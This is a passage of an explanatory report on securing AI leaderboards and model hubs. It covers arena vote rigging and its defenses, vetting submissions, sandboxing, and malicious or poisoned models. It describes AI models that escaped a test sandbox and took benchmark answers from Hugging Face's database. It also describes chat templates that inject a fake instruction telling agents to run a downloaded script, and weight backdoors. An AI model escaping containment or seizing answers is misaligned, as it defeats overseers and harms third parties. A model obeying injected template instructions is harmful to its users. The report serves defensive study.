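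Mir2k's late change is a real example of the kind of file swap that could defeat a leaderboard. An operator who tested these models on November 25 would have seen ordinary answers. Users who had pinned their download to the original version would have avoided the new template but would still have had the hidden program on their computers.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at people who let AI agents run commands. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

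Mir2k's two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, and timdedid's three had 482 in total. By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But KIberblick found an identical copy of one of timdedid's files on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads.

Düzgün notes that Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates in July 2025, about 16 months before this scan found attackers using them on Hugging Face. Suri and colleagues also published their work in 2025, so the lack of a known imitation so far is only weak evidence that nobody will try one.

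### Why attackers may not have needed leaderboards

These attackers had easier ways to find victims than climbing a leaderboard. Most used the name of a model people already trusted. This took almost no effort, while a simulated arena attack needed thousands of interactions to move a model a few places. Several of the fake models had no weights, so no leaderboard could have scored them.

They also had little time to earn a ranking. A new model has to collect votes before it appears in Arena's ranking, and Hugging Face removed some of these repositories within a day. An attacker whose malware runs as soon as someone loads the model also has little reason to wait for votes.

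Leaderboards may still have indirectly helped compromised models spread. Someone who saw DeepSeek or Qwen near the top of a ranking could have searched for the name on Hugging Face and found a malicious copy. None of the incident reports measures how often this happened.

A poisoned model that quietly favors negative articles about one company, like one in the TrojanClimb experiments, has an effect only while people keep using it. Its makers would need it to work well, and would gain more from a good rank than criminals looking for quick money would. The incidents of 2026 are therefore better evidence about such criminals than about attackers who want lasting influence.

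Someone who broke into the hub might not need a ranking, because they could alter models that were already popular. An intruder got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Flagged models in public code

The 2026 incidents involved several dozen repositories, but security scanners have flagged thousands of other models as unsafe, and developers use many of these anyway. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026.

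They found 3,757 of the models, or 22 percent, in at least one project. The models' names appeared in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 code repositories. The researchers also found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, as well as 185 software packages and over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face that referred to them.

A flag means that a scanner found something risky in a model's files, but the model is not necessarily malicious. An attacker may have planted code, or an honest developer may have chosen a file format that can run code. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 code repositories. Nguyen and colleagues use it to show how widely a risky file format can spread, not as an example of an attack.

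Protect AI's database also has a category for backdoors, but it covers only changes to a model's structure that produce harmful output for certain inputs. Suri and colleagues changed only the weights, so this check would probably not have flagged their models.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how developers used the flagged models. They analyzed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding files that only test other code. They converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program, marked where a flagged model's name appeared, and searched for recurring structures around those places.

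None of the recurring patterns included a check on the model's provenance or a step to remove unsafe content. Developers often turned off security settings or relied on permissive defaults. This method finds common habits, so it could miss a check that only a few projects make, and it would miss checks outside the code, such as a company's list of approved models. But if most developers verified their models in code, the researchers would probably have seen it.

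A model's name in public code does not prove that anyone runs that code. If people do run it, it may download the model again on each new machine. Unless the code specifies a fixed version, it downloads whatever files are in the model's repository at that time. An attacker who controlled a widely used model could therefore reach new installations of existing projects by changing the model's files.

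### Why nobody knows the number of victims

KIberblick criticized the headline of Düzgün's report for describing 2,428 downloads as more than 2,400 victims. Düzgün acknowledges in the report that a download count is not a count of people. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

In most of these cases, downloading the model was also not enough to cause harm. Victims of the fake Privacy Filter had to run a script on Windows, and victims of the Mir2k models had to copy a strange command from the model's answer. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 received a template that never displayed the command. The 1,946 downloads of those two models may therefore have led to very few infections.

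Hugging Face's counts leave out copies on other sites, and deleting a repository doesn't remove the files from computers that already have them.

The number of compromised models is just as uncertain. Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000, but Düzgün was looking mainly for harmful templates and for programs hidden in GGUF files. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. Among those, the share was about one in 45,000. Neither figure covers every way of hiding code in a model.

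Careless attackers are also easier to catch, so more careful ones may have avoided detection. Whoever made the fake Qwen2 models left backup files behind, and the AI agent published its own keys.

These gaps are larger for poisoned models. A program can check hundreds of thousands of templates without running the models, because the harmful instructions are in readable text. Finding a backdoor in the weights can require running the model with the right trigger, and nobody has tested millions of models this way. Users might not notice a backdoor either. If a review summary contained a phishing link, they could easily assume the link came from one of the reviews.

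## Protecting the vote

Arena operators cannot easily stop people from recognizing models by their answers, but they can make rigged votes harder to cast, or discard them afterwards. Most of these measures also inconvenience honest voters. Some do little against an attacker who made the model, and people who distribute a compromised model usually made it.

### What it costs to rig a ranking

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the Google and Arena team added up an attacker's costs as follows:

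total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number one account can take. The brackets around N/m mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. c_account is the price of an account, c_action is the price of one action, and c_detector is the one-time cost of building a program that recognizes the target model.

The team estimated that the detector would cost at most $440, which covers 200 prompts at about $2.20 each, with 50 answers per prompt from each of 30 models. If the arena had no defenses, the attacker would need only one account and each action would cost almost nothing, so the detector would account for nearly all of the attack's cost.

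In the simulation described earlier, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322 votes and about 18,000 interactions. If each account could submit 100 prompts (an illustrative limit), the attacker would need about 180 accounts. The cost of recognizing the model would depend on whether the arena accepted repeated prompts.

| Arena's rule | Prompts to prepare | Cost at $2.20 each |
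|---|---|---|
| Attackers can reuse prompts | 200 | $440 |
| Every vote needs a new prompt | 322 | About $700 |
| Every interaction needs a new prompt | 18,000 | $39,600 |

The strictest rule is much more expensive for the attacker because it takes about 56 prompts to cast each vote. A bill of $39,600 might deter a criminal like the one behind the fake Qwen2 models, whose main wallet had received about $5,000, but a large company could easily afford it.

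The simulation used old votes, but the number of votes needed for a small change at the top of the ranking may be similar today. In the Arena ranking that IT之家 reprinted in early September 2026, the second-place model had 72,099 votes and was two points behind the leader. By the same rough arithmetic as before, it would need about 415 extra wins to catch up.

### Logins, limits and CAPTCHAs

The Google and Arena team considered a required login the most effective way to raise the price of an account. An arena can ask for an email address, a social media profile or a phone number, and an attacker then needs one for every fake voter. Most honest users already have these, so signing up is easy for them. But they may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, which would change what the ranking measures.

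Requiring a login does little to protect the vote if fake accounts are easy to get, as they seem to have been for whoever promoted the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. Phone numbers are probably harder to get in bulk than email addresses, but asking for one would also turn away more of the honest voters.

Limiting the number of interactions per account forces an attacker to get more accounts. In the example above, cutting the limit from 100 interactions to 50 would double the number of accounts needed to 360. The team suggested basing the limit on ordinary use, for instance the median. That would restrict about half of users, including the arena's most active voters. A higher limit would restrict fewer people but let each fake account interact more.

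An arena can also limit the votes from each internet address, which does not require a login. Min and colleagues thought such daily limits could effectively stop someone who votes only on the target model, since moving up one place can take more than 10,000 interactions. But people in the same office or university may share an address, so a strict limit could block honest voters.

CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to tell people from programs. An attacker can pay a service to solve them automatically, and even at one cent each, 18,000 solutions would add only $180 to the attacker's bill. CAPTCHAs also take up honest users' time. If Arena required a ten-second puzzle for each of its 60 million monthly conversations, users would spend about 167,000 hours a month solving them.

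### Rejecting repeated prompts

An arena can ignore votes on prompts it has seen before, or give them less weight. An attacker who trains a separate detector for each prompt then has to collect answers from every model for each new prompt. The rule also discounts honest votes, because many people greet a chatbot in the same words or try the same well-known riddle on every new model.

The $39,600 estimate is probably too high for an attacker with a more general detector. Min and colleagues trained a single classifier to identify 25 models, and it was right 77 to 80 percent of the time on prompts it had not seen. Their rigging methods still worked with new prompts. At the prices used for the $2.20 estimate, the answers needed to train that classifier would cost about $90 to $260.

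The rule is even weaker against the model's owner. The $2.20 pays mostly for other models' answers, which are needed to train the detector to tell the target apart from them. An owner can look for a marker trained into the model or check a log of its answers, and neither method costs more when the prompt is new. The $39,600 cost therefore drops to almost zero, though the owner still has to pay for accounts and CAPTCHAs.

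Rejecting repeated prompts is more useful against people promoting a model they do not control than against the model's owner. It may also hinder an owner who wants to vote on every pair, since the owner would have to recognize other models too. But an operator worried mainly about compromised models would do better to make fake accounts expensive.

Image arenas can also alter the pictures so that software has trouble telling which model made them. Naseh and colleagues tested small changes designed to make the software attribute each image to a different model. The smallest changes reduced recognition accuracy from 90 to 75 percent, and the largest reduced it to 46 percent, still far above the 5 percent expected from guessing. Trying to remove the smallest changes with two standard methods lowered the attacker's accuracy slightly further, to 69 and 72 percent.

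The larger changes were also easier to see, which is a serious drawback when people are voting on how the images look. The arena would also have to generate extra images, because the method needs one from every other model for each prompt.

### Identifying abnormal voters

Honest voters often disagree about individual answers, but as a group they tend to prefer the same models. An account whose votes follow a very different pattern may therefore belong to an attacker. The Google and Arena team proposed a likelihood test to find such accounts. For each of an account's votes, the operator calculates the probability that an ordinary voter would have made the same choice. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record, L, and the test score is

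T = −2 ln L

A higher score means the account's voting record is less likely. The operator simulates many honest voters and checks how many of them score at least as high as the account. If fewer than 1 percent do, the test flags the account as suspicious.

Suppose someone votes on ten pairs, and in each pair one model is rated 100 points above the other. Honest voters would choose the higher-rated model 64 percent of the time. About 3 percent of them would choose the lower-rated model at least seven times, and about 0.6 percent would choose it at least eight times. The test would therefore flag a voter who chose it eight times but not one who chose it seven times.

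At this threshold, the test could wrongly flag up to 1 percent of honest voters, or about 4,800 of the 477,000 users in the team's data. The test would probably flag people with unusual tastes more often, including experts who notice errors that most voters miss.

Publishing the true ranking weakens the test. The operator uses the ratings to predict how an ordinary voter would behave, and anyone who can see the ratings can do the same. In the team's simulations, the test could identify attackers who voted at random on pairs that did not include their target, but attackers who used the public ranking easily evaded it.

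Min and colleagues tried the same test on their own attacks. It initially detected the stronger version of their method of voting on every pair. After they adapted the attack, the detection rate fell to 20 percent, while the attack lost less than 15 percent of its gain in rank. The version that needs only public ratings was hard to detect even without being adapted.

Limits on votes per account can make this test less effective. In the earlier example, 322 votes across 180 accounts is fewer than two per account, too few to show a preference for one model. An operator would have to find other evidence linking the accounts.

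A simpler rule suspends users who keep making the same choice. The simplest way to vote only on the target is to abstain in all other interactions. In one simulation, Min and colleagues suspended anyone who made the same choice 100 times in a row and discarded their next 200 votes. This removed about 80 percent of the gain from that strategy.

The rule might also suspend honest people who use the arena for free answers and rarely vote, although the ranking would lose few votes. It was not designed for the more effective strategy of voting on every pair. If accounts were limited to 100 interactions, the operator would also need to act on shorter runs of identical choices, which would affect more honest users.

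### Discarding improbable votes

An operator can also filter individual votes, which works the same way however many accounts the attacker has. Min and colleagues discarded votes in which a strong favorite lost. Their mildest filter removed these votes when the favorite's expected win rate was above 90 percent, and their strictest when it was above 70 percent. The table shows how many places the target models still gained.

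| Attacker's strategy | Mildest filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Voting only on the target and otherwise abstaining | 5 | 3 |
| Voting on every pair, using past votes | 10 | 6 |
| Voting on every pair, using only public ratings | 9 | 7 |

Even the strictest filter left the two strongest strategies with gains of six and seven places. The target models started far down the ranking, and the filter would be less effective near the top. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an expected win rate of 70 percent corresponds to a gap of about 147 points. In the November 2026 ranking, 26 points separated first place from tenth, so the filter would not have discarded any votes between those ten models.

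The filter would also discard many honest votes. If voters prefer one model 70 percent of the time, the other 30 percent of votes are not mistakes. Removing them would make the stronger model appear to win every time and push its rating too high. It would also be harder for a good model that started with a low rating to recover, because the filter would remove its wins against highly rated opponents.

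### Publishing less precise rankings

Public ratings can help attackers look like ordinary voters, so an operator can publish slightly inaccurate ones. The Google and Arena team tested this by adding random noise to each published rating and keeping the true ratings private. An attacker who relied on the published ratings would vote slightly differently from honest users. The operator could then check whether the published or the true ratings better explained an account's votes. More noise made attackers easier to detect, but it also moved models' published ranks further from their true ranks.

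This seems a poor tradeoff when ratings are close. If the noise has a standard deviation of five points, two models that are two points apart would swap places nearly 40 percent of the time. But the expected result of a vote between them would typically change by only about one percentage point, and the operator would need thousands of votes from the same attacker to detect that.

Secret noise would also conflict with Arena's commitment to outside checks. Arena says in its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that anyone can audit the leaderboard using its published ranking software and the part of its data that it releases. An audit would be much less useful if the published ratings were deliberately wrong.

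When a ranking depends on very few votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that the operator delay the update, collect more votes on the models concerned, or report their order more cautiously. They advise against treating votes as invalid just because they are influential.

Arena already reports some of this uncertainty. Next to each model's rank, it publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given the margins of error. Readers of reprinted tables may not see it. The September table in IT之家, for example, included margins of error for the scores but no rank spread.

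### Choosing whose votes and which prompts count

An arena could let everyone vote but count only verified people in its official ranking. Checking identities would make it much harder for one person to vote through 180 accounts. Honest voters would have to give up some privacy, and those willing to do so might not be typical users. The Google and Arena team cite earlier research in which paid online workers rated text very differently than school teachers did.

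Counting only verified users' votes also gives each of those votes more weight. If verified users cast a tenth of all votes, a model with 50,000 votes keeps 5,000. By the earlier arithmetic, gaining two points would then take about 30 extra wins instead of about 290. Verification would therefore have to make each rigged vote roughly ten times harder to cast for the leaderboard to stay as hard to rig as before.

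There is some evidence that smaller, more controlled rankings can be stable. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing the top model in MT-Bench, an expert-curated set of 3,355 comparisons, required removing 92 of them, or 2.7 percent. In the much larger Chatbot Arena data, removing just five votes was enough. But MT-Bench compared far fewer models, so wider gaps between them may explain much of the difference.

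Verification also does not stop an attacker from paying real people to vote. The Google and Arena team thought preventing this would be almost impossible if the attacker had enough money. At one minute each, 18,000 interactions would take 300 hours, or less than eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

Operators can also choose the prompts themselves, as most image arenas do, and replace them regularly so that attackers cannot prepare for a fixed set. Naseh and colleagues estimated that generating five images per model for one prompt would cost about $5.40 and allow an attacker to recognize about 85 percent of images. Preparing for all 280 prompts in their study would cost about $1,500. The attacker would have to pay again for each new set, although an owner who generated images only with their own model would pay much less.

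Honest voters could no longer ask their own questions, and the ranking would depend more on the operator's choices. Naseh and colleagues also considered using only prompts for which different models produce similar images. This would make the models harder to recognize but leave voters with less to compare.

### What Arena does in late 2026

Arena has adopted several of these measures but publishes few details about how it checks voters. When the Google and Arena team published their work in January 2025, the site already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how quickly people could use it, and a system for detecting malicious users. It was also adding logins and a CAPTCHA. The team referred readers to the operator's security policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the operator now labels as out of date.

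Neither the current policy nor Arena's *FAQ* mentions logins, CAPTCHAs or a ranking limited to verified voters. Arena offers free accounts on its home page, but people may not need one to vote. In the FAQ, Arena invites users to submit as many prompts and votes as they like, so there may be no fixed cap per account, although the site could still limit how quickly people vote.

More information is available on what happens after people vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the following changes.

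| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts | Removes about 10% of votes |
| July 2025 | Removes conversations in which users try to find out a model's identity | Affects under 4% of votes |
| September 2025 | Removes votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns | Not reported |
| January 2026 | Applies filters more consistently and removes duplicate votes in image and video arenas | Minimal changes in rank |
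| March 2026 | Lets only the person who wrote a prompt vote on the resulting videos | Not reported |

The filter for common prompts is much weaker than a rule that every prompt must be new. It applies only to the most frequent 0.5 percent of prompts and keeps some of the votes on those. This spares honest users who ask the same question as someone else, but it would not impose the $39,600 cost in the earlier example.

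Removing 10 percent of votes could itself change a close ranking, although filters do not remove votes based on their effect on the ranking. In January 2026, Arena reported minimal changes, which suggests that filtering has little effect on large leaderboards, but the company warned of larger swings on leaderboards with fewer votes.

Arena closed a more obvious gap by letting only the prompt's author vote on a pair of videos, so a group can no longer vote together on one comparison. People used to vote on videos in a public chat group, where several could vote on the same pair. The models' names appeared after two votes, and Arena counted only the votes cast before the names appeared.

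Arena has also increased the number of votes it collects. Since March 2026, it has turned 10 percent of its ordinary chat sessions into anonymous comparisons, and it began counting those votes in May. More honest votes make a ranking harder to manipulate. Arena's newer ranking of AI agents also uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces. The simulations of vote rigging did not cover such signals, so they do not show how hard this ranking would be to manipulate.

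The filter for abnormal voters is the measure most directly aimed at rigging. Arena has not published how the filter works, which may make it harder to evade. It has also not published how many votes the filter removes or how many of those seem to come from coordinated attacks, so outsiders cannot tell whether rigging attempts are common.

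## Vetting submissions and isolating the evaluation

The operator of a benchmark leaderboard can decide which models to list and can run the tests itself. These controls can stop made-up scores and keep malicious files from harming the operator's computers. They are much weaker against a poisoned model that works well, because such a model can meet every rule and its score can be genuine.

Operators also have to keep the test questions away from the people who make the models, and isolate the models from the operators' own systems. The two tasks overlap, since a model that can reach the internet during a test might send the questions to its maker.

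### From submission to listing

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025, tested thousands of strangers' models on its own machines. Submitters had to log in, and according to the leaderboard's FAQ, Hugging Face published the username behind each submission. This discouraged spam, but Suri and colleagues point out that Hugging Face accounts are easy to create, so a username would reveal little about an attacker.

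Hugging Face's *How to submit models on the Open LLM Leaderboard* required models to be public and their weights to be in Safetensors, a file format that stores numbers and does not run code when opened. Hugging Face rejected models that needed their own Python code, so a stable version of its standard loading software had to support the model already.

The leaderboard then tied the entry to the version of the files submitted. If the maker uploaded new weights later, the score still referred to the old ones. To get a new score, the maker had to ask the staff to remove the old entry before submitting the new version. Readers could therefore detect the file swaps described earlier, but only if they compared the version in the table with the one they were downloading.

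Hugging Face ran every test on its own cluster. It published the status of each request, the scores, and a breakdown by task with examples. Submitters did not report their own scores, so they could not make them up, but they could still train on the test questions, which were public.

The table also listed the precision at which Hugging Face had tested each model, and the same model could appear at both 16 bits and 4 bits. Readers could therefore see which version a score belonged to, which is helpful when quantization can change a model's behavior.

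Submitters could choose whether Hugging Face tested a model with its chat template. The Mir2k models showed that an attacker can put harmful instructions in a template without changing the weights. A score from a test without the template is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave for users, and an operator would do better to test the model with every file that users normally load.

### What submitters have to disclose

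MTEB, the leaderboard for embedding models, still accepts submissions and lets submitters run the tests, but it no longer takes scores directly from a model's own page, according to its results repository. Submitters now send their results to that repository, where maintainers and other contributors can question the results before a maintainer accepts them.

MTEB's *Adding a Model* asks for the model's exact version, links to its training code and data, and a list of the benchmark's datasets that the maker used in training. The public must be able to download the model or use it through an API. If a paper describes the model, the submitter must also reproduce its results on at least one benchmark. But submitters only have to fill in the details "to the extent possible", so they can leave out the training data.

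Submitters can also provide custom Python code for running their model, and this code becomes part of MTEB's software. Reviewers need to check the code for security as well as accuracy, because anyone who re-runs the model will also run the code.

MTEB uses the training information to calculate what Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, call a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training / all datasets in the benchmark)

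A model trained on 2 of 40 datasets would have a zero-shot score of 95 percent. Training on a dataset here usually means using the examples its creators provide for that purpose, so a lower score is not a sign of cheating, but the model may do less well on unfamiliar material. On the older English version of MTEB, the highest-ranked models reached their positions by training on the benchmark's tasks.

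At first, MTEB's default view hid any model with a known zero-shot score below 100 percent but still showed models whose makers had not disclosed their training data. Users complained that this punished honesty, and the maintainers replaced the filter with a more detailed display.

Any disclosure rule has a similar weakness, because an attacker who trained on the test questions can choose not to disclose it. Disclosure may be more useful after something goes wrong. If investigators find that a submitter lied about the training data, the operator can remove the model without proving that the submitter meant to harm anyone.

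The operator also needs to know which model a submission started from. Hugging Face treated copying someone else's model without attribution as a reason to flag a submission. The copying might be ordinary plagiarism, but hiding the original also makes it harder for a reviewer to see what the submitter changed.

Honestly reported scores can be hard to reproduce. When MTEB moved to its current repository, some models did much worse in the maintainers' tests than their makers had reported. Models in the BGE family, for instance, need a short piece of text before each input, and the maintainers matched the reported scores only after adding support for this. Other models need different prompts for different tasks. A gap between the reported score and a re-run is a good reason to ask how the submitter ran the test, but it is weak evidence of cheating until the operator has ruled out differences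 in setup.

### Keeping test questions from model makers

Suri and colleagues recommend that operators divide a benchmark's data into three parts.

| Part | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public validation data (a small share) | Everyone | Lets makers learn the format and adjust settings, but not train on it |
| Held-out validation data | The operator | Helps detect models trained on the public part |
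| Confidential test data (the majority) | The operator and trusted auditors | Determines the score |

The operator can check for forbidden training by comparing a model's results on the first two parts. If the operator divided the questions at random, a model that has seen neither part should do about equally well on both. Suppose each part has 200 questions, and a model answers 90 percent of the public ones correctly but only 70 percent of the held-out ones. Chance typically accounts for a difference of about four points, so the model has almost certainly seen some of the public questions. A gap of three points could easily be due to chance.

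Suri and colleagues suggest dataset inference, a family of methods that can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text in each part. This comparison may detect training that barely changed the number of correct answers.

Training on the public part should do little to raise a model's rank, because the score comes from the confidential part. The check therefore mainly serves to identify submitters who ignored the rules, whose models may deserve a closer look.

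Some leaderboards already used parts of this approach in 2025, according to Suri and colleagues. GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, had a separate test set and a public development set with a request not to train on it. SEAL, a group of leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI, also had separate test sets, kept its evaluation data private, and did not accept outside submissions. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a 2024 news article, mentions that the testing company Vals AI had developed private tests for finance and law.

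GAIA checked its users more strictly than the Open LLM Leaderboard did. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, varied how closely it examined a submission depending on whether it had verified the submitter. These checks make it harder to replace a banned account, but a verified person can still submit a compromised model.

An operator can keep its test questions secret most reliably by running the model on its own machines. If the model is available only through an API, its owner can save every question sent to it, so a single test may expose the whole set. This is less of a problem for downloadable models, which are the kind an attacker would use to spread malicious files or poisoned weights. The operator also has to limit repeated submissions, because submitters can learn a little about the hidden questions from each score.

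The main drawback of a confidential test is that outsiders cannot repeat it or look for mistakes, which can greatly affect a ranking. In February 2025, Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard after finding that its software had rejected some correct answers to math problems because of their formatting. tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average score on those problems rose by 4.66 percentage points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. If the test had been confidential, only the operator and its auditors could have found the problem.

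Auditors can reduce this risk, but readers then have to trust the auditors as well as the operator. Each additional person with access to the questions could also leak them.

Confidential questions stop an attacker from raising a mediocre model's rank by training it on the answers, but they do not reveal whether a model is poisoned either. A good model can keep most of its rank after poisoning, as the TrojanClimb speech model did.

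### Running models from strangers

Some models cannot run without custom code, often because they use a new design that the standard software does not yet support. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models at the time, so only a small minority need such code, but those models can be important. Siddiq and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

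The Open LLM Leaderboard's ban on custom code therefore kept out some legitimate models. In *Why is "trust_remote_code" not supported?*, Q-bert wanted to submit a collection of models based on Mamba, then a new design. The leaderboard's team replied that it could not allow this because the evaluation cluster was "not sandboxed for now". A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change or connect to.

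Banning custom code takes little effort and removes an easy way to attack the operator. Operators of agent benchmarks also need a sandbox, even for submissions that contain only weights, because the model runs commands as part of the test.

ryanvale (2026), in *下載 dataset 的那一刻，你其實已經在執行第三方程式*, a Chinese-language article on processing outside datasets, recommends restrictions that would work equally well for testing models. The operator would start a new machine for each job from a read-only system image and delete it afterwards, so malicious code could not remain and interfere with the next test. The machine would have access only to the files it needs and would hold no administrator credentials for the operator's other systems.

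The sandbox would also block outgoing connections by default, and the operator would allow specific addresses only when a job needs them. This would make it harder for malicious code to download more software or send the test questions to the attacker. ryanvale warns against accepting a vague assurance that a sandbox exists. The team should be able to explain exactly what the sandbox isolates and which exceptions remain.

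The operator should also keep the answer key and the scoring software away from the model, to prevent exploits like the one Wang and colleagues found in SWE-bench Verified. One way is to copy the model's answers to another machine and score them there. If the answers are programs, the second machine has to run them, so it needs its own sandbox. The final score should then come from software that those programs cannot change.

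### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Processing an uploaded file can put a whole platform at risk if the machine that handles it has access to other systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing machine, then obtained credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

The intruder reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials for its services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and it verified that its published software was clean. When it published this account on July 16, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data.

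The dataset got in through ordinary processing, so an operator who vets only models can miss a similar attack. Leaderboards that accept new test sets, result files or configuration files should treat those as untrusted too. Hugging Face closed the routes the intruder used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

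On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them, with some safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The models escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and took them from its production database.

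An operator cannot rely on a private repository to protect the test answers if a capable model can attack the company that hosts it. Storing the answers offline until scoring would give the model less to find. This takes little effort for a small test set, though it makes frequent automatic scoring less convenient.

OpenAI had not given the models direct internet access. The models could connect only to an internal service that supplied software packages, and they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in it. Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that letting every agent reach a shared component with network access was a basic design mistake. Security engineers normally assume that a sandbox will eventually fail, so they add monitoring and other barriers to limit the damage.

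Security experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) think the models with the strongest hacking abilities may need test environments with no outside connection. For many benchmarks, an operator could install the necessary packages and then disconnect the machine. Benchmarks that test web browsing would be harder to run this way without a realistic copy of the websites.

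Most leaderboards face a smaller risk than OpenAI did. An embedding model that only turns text into numbers cannot run commands by itself, so the main danger is malicious code in its files. The July incident is much more relevant to agent leaderboards, where the operator gives the model tools and a computer.

The incident also shows why operators should keep good records. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack data. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

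### Flagging and removing models

Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard could report a model by opening a public discussion with the word "FLAG". Common reasons were training on the test data and copying another model without credit. The staff kept a list of flagged models in the leaderboard's code. A code change by Habib shows that each entry linked to the relevant discussion, so readers could see why a model was flagged. Makers could open a discussion to dispute a flag, which is important because a competitor could file false reports.

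Reports on a model's own Hugging Face page offer less protection. Suri and colleagues note that the owner can close a report, which hides it from visitors unless they choose to view closed reports. Even open reports are easy to miss. Several users had reported that PromptGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked most content as unsafe, but a new user might not notice these reports before downloading the model. Suri and colleagues recommend adding a label for security reports and warning anyone who views or downloads the affected model.

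Hugging Face's newer benchmark leaderboards have a similar weakness. According to EvalEval, a model's owner can close other people's proposed scores or hide results in their own repository. The owner of a compromised model could therefore remove an unfavorable result and leave a flattering one. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes the submissions as versioned, so some record of a change should remain. But few people choosing a model are likely to look for it. Warnings would be more reliable if the leaderboard's operator controlled them.

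MTEB's documentation lists a way to report contaminated models. Like most flags on the Open LLM Leaderboard, these reports are about unfair scores. Users can notice a score that seems too good, but they can't report a backdoor that never appears in their own use. Community flagging is therefore much better at finding inflated scores than well-hidden poisoning.

Operators also have to decide what to do with an entry after they find a problem. After the confusion over the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons for public review, according to a statement Willison reproduced. This let people see how the listed model had won its votes. An operator that removes a model for security reasons should similarly replace the entry with a notice. Otherwise, people who have already installed the model may never learn why it disappeared.

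### The cost of stricter checks

The Open LLM Leaderboard's approach gave readers the most protection against invented scores, but it also left the operator with the most work.

| Leaderboard | Who runs the tests | Who can reject or remove a result | Open to new models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | No |
| MTEB | The submitter | MTEB's maintainers | Yes |
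| Hugging Face's benchmark leaderboards | The model's maker or anyone else | The model's owner | Yes |

If each of the Open LLM Leaderboard's roughly 11,000 evaluations had taken ten hours on one graphics processor at an illustrative $2 an hour, the total would have been about $220,000. Large models would cost more because they need several processors at once. Correcting a mistake can add to the cost, although an operator that saves the models' answers can often fix a grading error without rerunning the models.

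Other operators have also stopped accepting models. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, said it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025 and take no new submissions. It did not give cost as the reason. When announcing the end of the Open LLM Leaderboard, burtenshaw praised the many community leaderboards for sharing the work. One developer replied that independent makers no longer had a leaderboard for comparing their models with others.

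Strict admission rules can hurt hobbyists, who may struggle to prove their identity, document their training and pay for tests as easily as a large company can. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a button that showed only models from a chosen list of trusted providers, including EleutherAI and Mistral. Unlike a ban, the button let readers decide whether to exclude other models. Using it would have hidden most attackers with new accounts, along with every honest newcomer.

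Established developers can also misuse privileged access. *The Leaderboard Illusion* described Chatbot Arena's private testing policy as undisclosed. Admission rules should therefore be public and apply equally to well-known companies, even if the operator checks unknown submitters more closely.

An operator with a small budget could accept self-reported scores but re-run the tests on any model that reaches the top 20 before listing it there. This would concentrate spending on the models that readers are most likely to try. Re-running a random one in ten of the remaining entries could discourage cheating further down the table, since someone with five inflated entries would have about a 41 percent chance of at least one being checked.

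## Examining a model for hidden code and hidden behaviour

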